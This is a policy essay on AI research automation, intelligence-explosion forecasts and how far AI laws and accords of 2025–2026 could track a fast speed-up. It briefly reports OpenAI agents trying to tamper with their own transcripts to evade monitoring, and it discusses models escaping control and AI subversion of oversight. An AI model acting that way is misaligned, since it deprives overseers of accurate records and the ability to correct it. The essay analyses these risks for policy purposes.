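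Both camps did much worse at predicting discoveries. They expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In September 2026, according to Live Science, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, AI-written proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI settled VP ≠ VNP, a central question about the limits of computation, open since the late 1970s. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis came the same month.

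Few people reading the forecast in 2025 would have expected that it could be defended only by disputing the word "independently" or by saying that mathematics isn't science. The word is open to dispute because people chose these problems, and because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The 88 hours of work also counts against the essay's claim that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool that could not work on its own for long periods.

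The failure came where theory would predict it. A computer can check a proof in minutes, so mathematics gives AI the quick, reliable feedback that biology lacks. MacAskill and Moorhouse had predicted this difference between the two fields in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Some AI research also gets quick feedback, because code is easy to test, but testing a new way of training a frontier model may take months and a great many chips.

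The economic forecasts have held up much better. Both camps expected AI to spread gradually and people to keep doing most jobs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These results fit the ordinary growth and low unemployment that Thompson described in May. But the effects the executives reported are from the past, and can't show what the much stronger models of late 2026 will do.

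It is too early to judge the forecasts about strong AGI. In November 2025 the three *AI 2027* writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. They had moved these back from 2028 and 2031 because progress was slower than they expected and they had improved their forecasting model, so their revisions do not always shorten their timelines. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected strong AGI much later, have been right about office work so far. Both camps were wrong about mathematics, an error that a government watching only employment figures would have missed.

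### Why fast capability need not mean fast impact

Cunningham and colleagues explain how this gap between laboratories and the economy could last. The feedback loop needs only the narrow skills that improve AI algorithms. Economic growth depends on broader skills, such as coping with an unfamiliar workplace, which may improve much more slowly. AI research could then accelerate for some time without a matching acceleration in the economy. But the gap might close suddenly if automated researchers found a way for AI to learn new jobs from a few examples.

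Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, sets out what would have to happen for a superintelligent system to cause a catastrophe quickly:

1. Someone builds the system.
2. It already has the knowledge it needs, or can acquire that knowledge quickly.
3. It can quickly turn knowledge into control over something dangerous.
4. Knowledge and control together are enough to cause a catastrophe.
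5. The system, or someone directing it, soon uses them that way.

If any of these fails, capabilities can't grow fast this way. Luuk thinks the second is the weakest when the system needs a new physical technology. Intelligence helps a scientist choose which idea to test, but it doesn't make the test itself any faster.

A simple model shows how this limits the advantage of being clever. Suppose one idea in ten is useful. A brilliant researcher identifies a useful one 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random, so 91% of tests succeed. A mediocre researcher identifies one only 10% of the time and also picks at random otherwise, so 19% succeed. The brilliant researcher is about five times as fast. If useful ideas are rarer, the advantage grows, but never beyond nine times, the ratio of 90% to 10%. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect chooser took 902 units of time when each test was slow,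 compared with 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster.

The model probably makes physical research look slower than it would be. In the model, greater intelligence improves the choice of test but not the test itself, although a better scientist might design a shorter test or learn more from each result. The model also has a single agent testing ideas, while a company with millions of automated researchers could test many at once if it had the laboratories. Luuk acknowledges that when everything the system needs is digital, tests take seconds and the protection that slow tests provide mostly disappears. A system that already has access to something dangerous may not need to discover anything to cause harm.

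The definition of "fast" matters even more, because Luuk uses it to mean minutes to a couple of weeks. Most of the policy proposals concern changes that take months to two years, and Luuk calls anything that takes months to years "slow". An experiment that delays a new weapon by a year would rule out the quickest takeover scenarios, but a government may need more than a year to pass a law. Luuk's argument is therefore good evidence against an overnight catastrophe but much weaker evidence that ordinary lawmaking could keep up.

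In the digital simulations, requiring authorisation at ten points cut a superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The superintelligent agent wastes almost no time on bad ideas, so it spends most of its time waiting for permission. Banks, laboratories and power companies can impose such checks without knowing the value of *r*, but the checks only work if the system cannot get round them.

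### What would settle the matter

Better measurement could narrow the disagreement. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, nearly twice as much as learning all the other inputs combined. Companies know how much computation their recent models needed, but outsiders have had to guess since about 2024.

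Cunningham and colleagues also want the breakdown of research spending that Chan and colleagues asked for. To find out whether computing power is the real limit on research progress, a company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff time and computing power and compare the results. This would be expensive. It would be cheaper to vary the amount of AI labour, and cheapest to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

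| What to observe | Signs of an explosion | Signs against one |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of new models on a fixed set of tasks | Gains speed up while computing power grows slowly | Gains fade when computing power stops growing |
| Research output after each new model | Each index point adds well over 15% | The gain per point stays below the threshold or shrinks |
| Experiments | Small ones reliably predict full-size results | Each advance needs larger tests |
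| Tasks that people still do | The list keeps shrinking, including choosing problems | The same few tasks remain and hold up the rest |
| Time from one generation to the next | It keeps falling | It stops at several months |

Ord recommends that companies report the last of these, especially for the main training run and for the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. He also warns against expecting too much from any single number. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% after that would be alarming, but it would not prove that progress was heading for infinity, and slow growth now would not rule that out for the future. If *r* is close to 1, as some estimates suggest, small measurement errors will be enough to hide whether progress is heading for infinity.

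If AI ran the whole research process at one company for a year, with no added chips, and the pace of progress held steady or slowed, the case for an explosion would be much weaker. If instead each generation of AI arrived sooner and improved research by more than the last, the outside bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would have to appear very soon to make a difference. Companies would see either result months before anyone else unless they were required to report the figures.

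## What existing rules would catch, and how long new ones take

Some companies already have to report on how they use their unreleased models. California has required this since January 2026, and New York will from January 2027. Illinois has passed a law too, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws. The European Union has its AI Act, and six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026.

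Suppose that in January 2027 a large American AI company gives its researchers a new model that it has no plans to sell. By the end of March, the company's research is moving five times as fast. Nobody gets hurt, no model escapes, and the company keeps all its promises. Would anyone outside the company find out, and could they do anything about it?

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenues above $500 million a year. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use of its models. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risk from internal use, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses.

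The company in the example would probably send a summary in about April, but it might not mention speed. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading control. Faster research might lead to any of these but is not one of them. A company that honestly thought the risk was low could report that without revealing how much of its research was done by AI.

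The company would have no incident to report either. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign government could copy the research model without creating a reportable incident.

Even the Hugging Face attack might not qualify. Nobody died, but the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, and OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not their honesty, so that exception might not apply. Lawyers would still have to argue over whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk".

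A worried employee might be the best source of information. SB 53 forbids companies to punish employees for telling California's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger, but it protects only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who noticed that experiments were finishing five times as fast would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

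Even if officials learned everything, SB 53 would not let them stop the research. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and the company in the example has committed none. If the company had promised in its framework to pause at a certain level of automation, breaking that promise would be a violation. But it could rewrite the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

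Events in 2026 resembled this example but were milder. Anthropic's jump from 1% to 26% in lightly supervised AI research happened while SB 53 was in force. The public knows about it because Anthropic published the figures in September, which SB 53 did not require.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act copies most of this. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires the same quarterly summaries and uses nearly the same definitions, so a New York official could also read the company's summary and learn nothing about how fast the company is moving.

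New York's law is stricter than California's in some ways. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, and they need the state's agreement to send summaries on a different schedule. Large developers must register and pay the costs of the office that supervises them. That office may share the summaries with other government bodies, whereas California's law mentions sharing incident and whistleblower reports but not these summaries. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

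In other ways New York's law is weaker. It has no whistleblower protections, and it covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. Legislators also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. For the smallest company that the law's main duties cover, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

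The new office's power to write rules may be the most useful difference. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, those rules could include additional reporting requirements. The office could therefore try to make companies report how much of their research is done by AI, without waiting for the legislature. It would first need staff who know what to ask for. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes an office that had only just opened registration in November, about six weeks before the law takes effect.

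### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act probably covers internal use, but Kwon and Casper (2026) have to combine several provisions to show this in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for the company's "own use". Its duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, begin when a company places a model on the market. But one of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Giving a model tools and access to the company's computers would probably count.

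The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think a company speeding up its own commercial development should not qualify. These boundaries are untested. A company could also argue that a model it used only in California was never in service in Europe.

A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can comply. Companies that sign it must assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They must also write detailed reports on the abilities and test results of models they place on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the company's general safety framework. The European Commission would then know what the company had promised to do, but not how capable the new model was or how fast the research was going.

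The Commission could do more than either state if it found a violation. It can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, though this would achieve little if the model were not for sale.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Under the accord, a company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works, and a board committee should oversee everyone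 involved.

An auditor might well notice that research had sped up fivefold, so the accord could produce better information than the state laws. But none of the four layers requires anyone to report the speedup to a government. The accord has no legal force, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

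The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord mentions possible future laws, and its four layers could become the basis of one.

| | Main duties | Internal use | Deadlines | Maximum sanction |
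|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Publish a safety framework, summarise internal risks for the state, report critical incidents | Covered as a possible source of catastrophic risk | Summaries every three months or on the company's own schedule; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| **RAISE Act** | Much the same, plus registration | Covered in the same way, if the model has a link to New York | Summaries every three months or on an agreed schedule; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
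| **EU AI Act and code** | Assess and reduce serious risks, report on models and serious incidents | Probably covered if the system is in service in Europe | Model reports by the time of release; first incident reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **White House accord** | Internal controls, internal checks, outside audit, board oversight | Covered during training and deployment | None | None |

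### What officials would need to know

In the example, a government would have no reliable way of learning about the speed-up, partly because internal use has no obvious starting point. Both state laws call for a company to review its safety measures before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Ten researchers might try the model in January and a thousand might depend on it by March, without anyone deciding to deploy it.

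The model may also keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March the system could be much more capable, though no single change was large enough to require disclosure under the company's own criteria.

Giving investigators more power would not necessarily solve this. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would let the US Department of Energy demand a company's code, training data and model weights. But officials would first have to know which company to ask, and they would have little reason to ask about a model that a company used only internally. The bill would also punish companies mainly by forbidding them to deploy a model, and it defines deployment as letting outsiders use the model.

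Regular reports of the right figures would work better. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend four that governments could collect confidentially:

- **AI use in high-stakes decisions.** This could show whether people still decide, for example, when to begin a major training run.
- **AI subversion incidents.** A rise in attempts by AI systems to undermine research or its supervision would be a warning even if none succeeded.
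- **The distribution of computing power.** A company that was automating its research would probably devote more of its chips to running AI researchers.
- **The capital share of research spending.** As AI replaced human researchers, more of the budget would go on computing and less on salaries.

Officials would have to read these figures together, because a company might buy more chips just to serve more customers or train larger models. But if it was also letting AI make more of the important decisions, and people were finding more defects in the AI's work, officials would have good reason to investigate.

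Chan, Padarath and colleagues also worry about what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. Suppose reviewers used to check half of all new code. If the amount of code grows fivefold and they check no more than before, they see only a tenth of it. AI could help them check more, if they can trust it.

At least a few people in government would need each company's own figures. Governments might collect some figures only as industry-wide totals, to protect commercial secrets, but totals can hide a large speed-up at one company. If one company is working at five times its old speed and four others of the same size have not changed, the average speed-up is 1.8 times. An official who saw only that average could not distinguish this from a modest improvement at all five.

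They would also need to know which figures should worry them. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of automation, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither has proposed a level that would trigger limits. Some measures also come too late. Counts of serious defects, for instance, reveal inadequate supervision only after somebody has found the defects.

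### How long a new rule takes

If existing rules are inadequate, governments can write better ones. SB 53 is an encouraging example. A legislator proposed it on 7 January 2025, and it became law on 29 September (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, just under a year after the proposal.

But California had a head start, because SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor had vetoed the year before (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 53 also required little that was new to the major companies, which, according to its preamble, already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A law that let officials halt research would probably face much more opposition.

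The RAISE Act took longer. New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes. Legislators then had to pass those changes, which she signed in March 2026. The law will take effect more than eighteen months after it first passed, and the new office does not have to publish its first annual report until January 2028.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with no specific duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added those duties during the negotiations, and they began to apply in August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that helps choose employees, were due to apply in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed most of these duties to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028. The Commission wanted the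 delay largely because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready, and passing the Act faster would not by itself have produced them sooner.

The table shows how much AI progress would happen during each of these delays at ten times today's pace. By some estimates, AI progress could reach that pace within about a year and a half of full automation. The comparison is rough because the starting points differ.

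| Measure | From | To | Time taken | Progress at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Proposal, April 2021 | Application, December 2027 | About 80 months | 67 years |
| EU general-purpose duties | Proposal, April 2021 | Application, August 2025 | About 51 months | 43 years |
| RAISE Act | First passage, June 2025 | Effect, January 2027 | About 18 months | 15 years |
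| SB 53 | Proposal, January 2025 | Effect, January 2026 | About 12 months | 10 years |
| EU postponement | Proposal, November 2025 | Effect, July 2026 | About 8 months | 7 years |
| White House accord | News of the Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Signing, September 2026 | 2 to 3 months | About 2 years |

The larger figures are not literal forecasts, because such a pace would be very unlikely to last for years. But even a law that took one year to pass would arrive after ten years of progress. A legislature that began a bill in December 2016 and finished it in December 2026 would have started before the transformer was published, and its bill would have been written for a technology that hardly resembled the current one.

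Early information could help more than a faster legislature, because it would let lawmakers start sooner. In the model that gives the tenfold estimate, research speeds up gradually and takes about 17 months to become ten times as fast. AI makes a little over three years' worth of progress in that time, so a legislature that began at the start and took 17 months would finish about three years behind. If it waited until research was already ten times as fast, and the pace then held steady, the same 17 months would put it fourteen years behind.

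Reporting deadlines have the same problem. At ten times today's pace, a quarterly summary would cover what is now two and a half years of progress. California's 15 days for reporting an incident would cover five months' worth, and even New York's 72 hours would cover a month's worth.

Definitions would also go out of date. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, ten years of progress would cut it by a factor of about 59,000. Someone could then match a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations with fewer than 2 × 10²¹, far below the threshold in both state laws. From January 2027, a California agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but legislators would still have to adopt them. The leading companies would stay covered because they have already trained models above the threshold, but many of their imitators would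 not.

### Laws made in an emergency

Governments can move much faster when they are frightened. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Justice Department sent Congress proposals for new anti-terrorism powers in little more than a week. The House passed the final USA PATRIOT Act on 24 October, the Senate passed it the next day, and President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks. It was a major law that greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers.

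Passing the Patriot Act quickly had a downside. Section 215 of the Act let the government obtain business records and other "tangible things" for terrorism investigations. From 2006, the National Security Agency relied on it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including the calls of people who weren't suspected of anything. The public learned of this only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked a secret court order.

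In 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the programme and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that section 215 had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection that year. Legislators had tried to limit the danger in 2001 by making some of the surveillance powers expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 they made most of those powers permanent.

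This history supports both sides of the argument over preparation. Congress acted quickly partly because officials had drafts and old requests ready, including some that it had refused in the 1990s. People who want governments to plan for an intelligence explosion can reasonably say that the drafts that already exist when a crisis comes will become law. People who fear emergency powers can reply that the drafts available in 2001 were the ones security agencies wanted, and that it took fourteen years to settle what one of them meant.

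An intelligence explosion might not produce the kind of public shock that made Congress act after the attacks of 2001. In the example, nobody outside the company has seen anything. Even if officials did find out and Congress again took 45 days, AI advancing ten times as fast as today would make as much progress in that time as it would in about fifteen months at today's pace. This is far better than ten years, but it is still roughly the gap between the releases of ChatGPT and Claude 3.

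The president might be able to act without Congress. Parekh reported that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026, although Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. But taking a product off the market does not necessarily stop the company from using it for research. Officials would have to know about internal research to order a stop to it, and courts might disagree about whether older powers allowed such an order.

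### Bad rules or slow rules

Even if California could pass a law in a single day, passing SB 53 again word for word would not make the company in the example report how fast its research was going. The law would still define an incident narrowly, leave the word "extensively" undefined, and provide no power to pause research. Legislators could correct all of these gaps now, while AI research is still well short of ten times its old speed. Amodei's proposed law would correct several of them.

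Slowness becomes the main problem when a government waits for evidence before it starts writing a rule. Suppose officials learn of a speed-up from a quarterly report, and a new law then takes a year. They could act after about fifteen months. If a law already required monthly figures and let officials pause the research on stated conditions, they might act within six weeks. If AI were advancing at ten times today's pace, the first delay would allow twelve and a half years' worth of progress at today's rate, and the second about fifteen months' worth.

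Even the best law would leave some delays. Officials would have to decide whether the figures showed a real acceleration, and the company might challenge their decision in court. Technical standards take years to write, as Europe found. A power to pause research would not repair a hospital's computers. Staff, standards and repairs have to be in place before the research speeds up, and they need some of the same experts and money as ordinary AI policy.

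## Does near-term policy compete with preparation?

Near-term policy deals with harm that AI is doing now or will probably do soon, such as job losses, chatbots that are unsafe for children, and higher electricity bills. Some people who fear an intelligence explosion regard this work as a distraction, and some people who work on present harms think the same about preparing for one. Near-term policy and preparation could compete for public attention, for legislators' time and votes, or for money and expert staff. A measure meant for one could also undo what a measure meant for the other achieves. How much they conflict may differ in each case, since a voter can worry about both problems at once, but an engineer who works on one has less time for the other.

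### Public attention

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people judge such dangers, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". An existential risk threatens human extinction or something about as bad.

Legislators have made the same charge. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called fears for humanity's survival exaggerated, though it did not rule out a catastrophe, and wanted policymakers to focus on more immediate problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation. One of the essay's co-authors has made the charge more harshly, arguing that rich countries' fear of extinction attracts investment at poorer countries' expense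 and ignores people who are suffering now.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge of distraction into steps. Talk of extinction supposedly brings hype and investment to AI and makes technology executives more prominent in the debate, which then draws effort away from work on present harms. Each step is open to doubt. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and extra investment doesn't have to stop anyone from working on biased software. But the paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract people from present harms.

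The reverse complaint is that focusing on present harms distracts from larger ones. *Big bang, low bar* objects that critics like *Nature*'s editors want to dismiss the larger risk or treat it as far off. A legislature that has passed a law on chatbots can also tell voters that it has dealt with AI.

Some present harms may matter for both near-term policy and preparation. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harm from existing systems can make other catastrophes worse. For example, if fake videos left people unable to agree on basic facts, a government would find it harder to manage a pandemic. The paper does not estimate how likely such effects are.

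Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether frightening headlines about AI distract people from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) describes their three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ only in content.

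Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's views of *immediate* harms, compared with the control group. The adjusted P-value is corrected for the large number of tests, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

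| View of immediate harms | First test | June test |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5 scale) | +0.18 (adjusted P below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Their likelihood (1–10 scale) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Their impact (1–10 scale) | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only the fall of 0.42 in May suggests distraction, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not reappear in June. Based on the June result's unadjusted P-value, the true effect that month was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, which would rule out a fall as large as May's. But half the May participants were British and all the June participants were American, so both results could be right. The same headlines raised worry about existential risk by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms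 than existential ones.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating this study as proof that the distraction claim is false. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a legislator with time for one bill has to choose. The experiments also measured opinions after a few headlines, so they could not show how years of coverage affect a government's priorities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, says the result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. In a University of Zurich announcement, Gilardi concludes more modestly that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

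The article also reports tests in only one direction, so it does not show whether reading about biased software makes people less worried about extinction. But Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health make people more concerned about AI. The evidence therefore suggests that attention to near-term harms and attention to extinction risk support each other, at least among ordinary citizens.

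### Votes and legislative time

A bill's sponsors often have to give something up to win votes. In American AI policy the usual concession is preemption, meaning that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A company that dislikes dealing with many different state rules may accept a federal one in exchange for preemption.

The main AI safety bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, includes such a concession. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

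On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of another bill, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of casualties or damage above the thresholds in California's SB 53. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours.

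In return, companies would be exempt from state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States would keep many of their protections against present harms, including laws on child safety and civil rights, but lose the laws most relevant to an intelligence explosion. People who make the distraction charge would expect the opposite.

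Hashim thinks the federal rules would be a poor replacement. Evaluators would not need a licence, so Charlie Bullock expects them to compete by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the bill does not require the court to consider the harm from letting the model go ahead. The bill would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

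The bill's rigidity would be a particular problem if AI research accelerated. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. If federal law overrode the RAISE Act, New York's new office could no longer add reporting rules either, and Congress would have to make any such improvement. Hashim considers some parts of Anthropic's draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research, but making those provisions stricter would require another act of Congress.

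Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and would change. Six weeks later, Amodei was calling for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Hashim thinks Anthropic was protecting itself from an executive branch that had already targeted it, which would explain why the company wanted a court to approve every order. The fear was reasonable, but requiring court approval would also delay an honest government.

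The difficulties of the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan's proposal, had little to do with near-term AI policy. The two parties had more to gain from fighting each other than from passing it, and no chatbot bill displaced it. Hashim reported in the summer, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, that House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a win before the midterm elections and that Republican leaders were sceptical too.

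In *Locked Down*, an essay written before the elections, Leicht wanted Congress to pass a basic AI law soon, even though he accepted that it might write a better one if it took longer. His reason was that the White House and the security agencies were meanwhile gaining control of AI through informal requests to companies and secret decisions.

### What the midterms changed

Near-term concerns were prominent in the November elections. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, says that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. Merchant's *A generative election* (2026) reports that voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Democrats aired advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and governors'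 races.

Hardly any of this concerned automated AI research. But the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks their win made a strong law on frontier AI much more likely. He expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing, government approval for the most powerful models, and a narrower override of state laws. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) also reports that the result disrupted Republican plans to override state laws on AI and privacy.

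It is harder to say how much near-term concerns about AI contributed. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres helped the Democrats win. Hashim thinks AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Both could be right, since an issue can help a party without deciding the result. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by the AI industry's campaign groups lost. This is weaker evidence that these concerns mattered than it looks, because 2026 was a terrible year for Republicans generally.

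Near-term concerns probably helped by giving politicians a reason to talk about AI and by making it look safer to oppose AI companies. But they did not create public demand for limits on automated research. If Congress passes such limits, it will be partly because voters who were angry about prices and President Trump elected people who also want to regulate AI.

Congress could also respond to those voters without doing anything about frontier AI. In *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2026), a discussion published three days after the vote, Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society expected politicians of every kind to claim that they were "sticking it to big tech". He did not know whether voters would care most about their utility bills or about broader limits on corporate power. A member of Congress who had kept electricity prices down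 might reasonably think the voters were satisfied. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen recalled that interest in regulation after ChatGPT's release lasted about six months.

WilmerHale expects the new Congress to hold hearings on how companies test their models and on whether recent staff changes have weakened the federal centre that evaluates them. It also expects hearings on chip exports, military AI, cyberattacks, biased models and companies' donations to the White House ballroom. These hearings would put frontier safety on the agenda alongside other issues, but committee time is limited, and a ballroom donation is easier to explain on television than a measure of research automation. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so nobody yet knows which subjects will get the time. Even a popular bill will need several Republican votes in the Senate and the president's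 signature.

The data-centre measures may have a more direct effect. Hashim quotes a warning from Goldman Sachs that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data-centre capacity. Researchers need computing power for experiments, so a ban passed because of concerns about electricity bills could slow AI development more than some laws intended to slow it. I wouldn't rely on this effect. A company short of chips might keep its researchers supplied and serve fewer customers, or build in another country with weaker oversight. The bans also apply to data centres that hospitals could use to defend themselves.

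### Money and expert staff

Kapoor and Narayanan complain that calling bioterrorism an AI risk draws money away from pandemic defences. I know of no good measurement of how much money or staff time near-term AI policy and preparation take from each other, but their budgets are very different in size. The wage subsidy that Leicht and Ball suggest would cost the US Treasury $6.3 billion in the first year if it covered a million junior workers on $60,000 salaries. The EU AI Office started with €46 million. A government could match that with about 1% of the cost of the subsidy, so lack of money is a poor reason to choose between helping workers and preparing for an intelligence explosion.

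Experts are scarcer. A wage subsidy needs labour economists and tax officials, who would be little use in an AI laboratory. But checking a new chatbot, investigating an accident and designing a way to verify a pause all compete for the few people who can tell whether a model is deceiving its testers. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that external evaluation organisations have the greatest concentration of expertise outside the developers. Two of them, METR and Redwood Research, took on the evaluation of what went wrong at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

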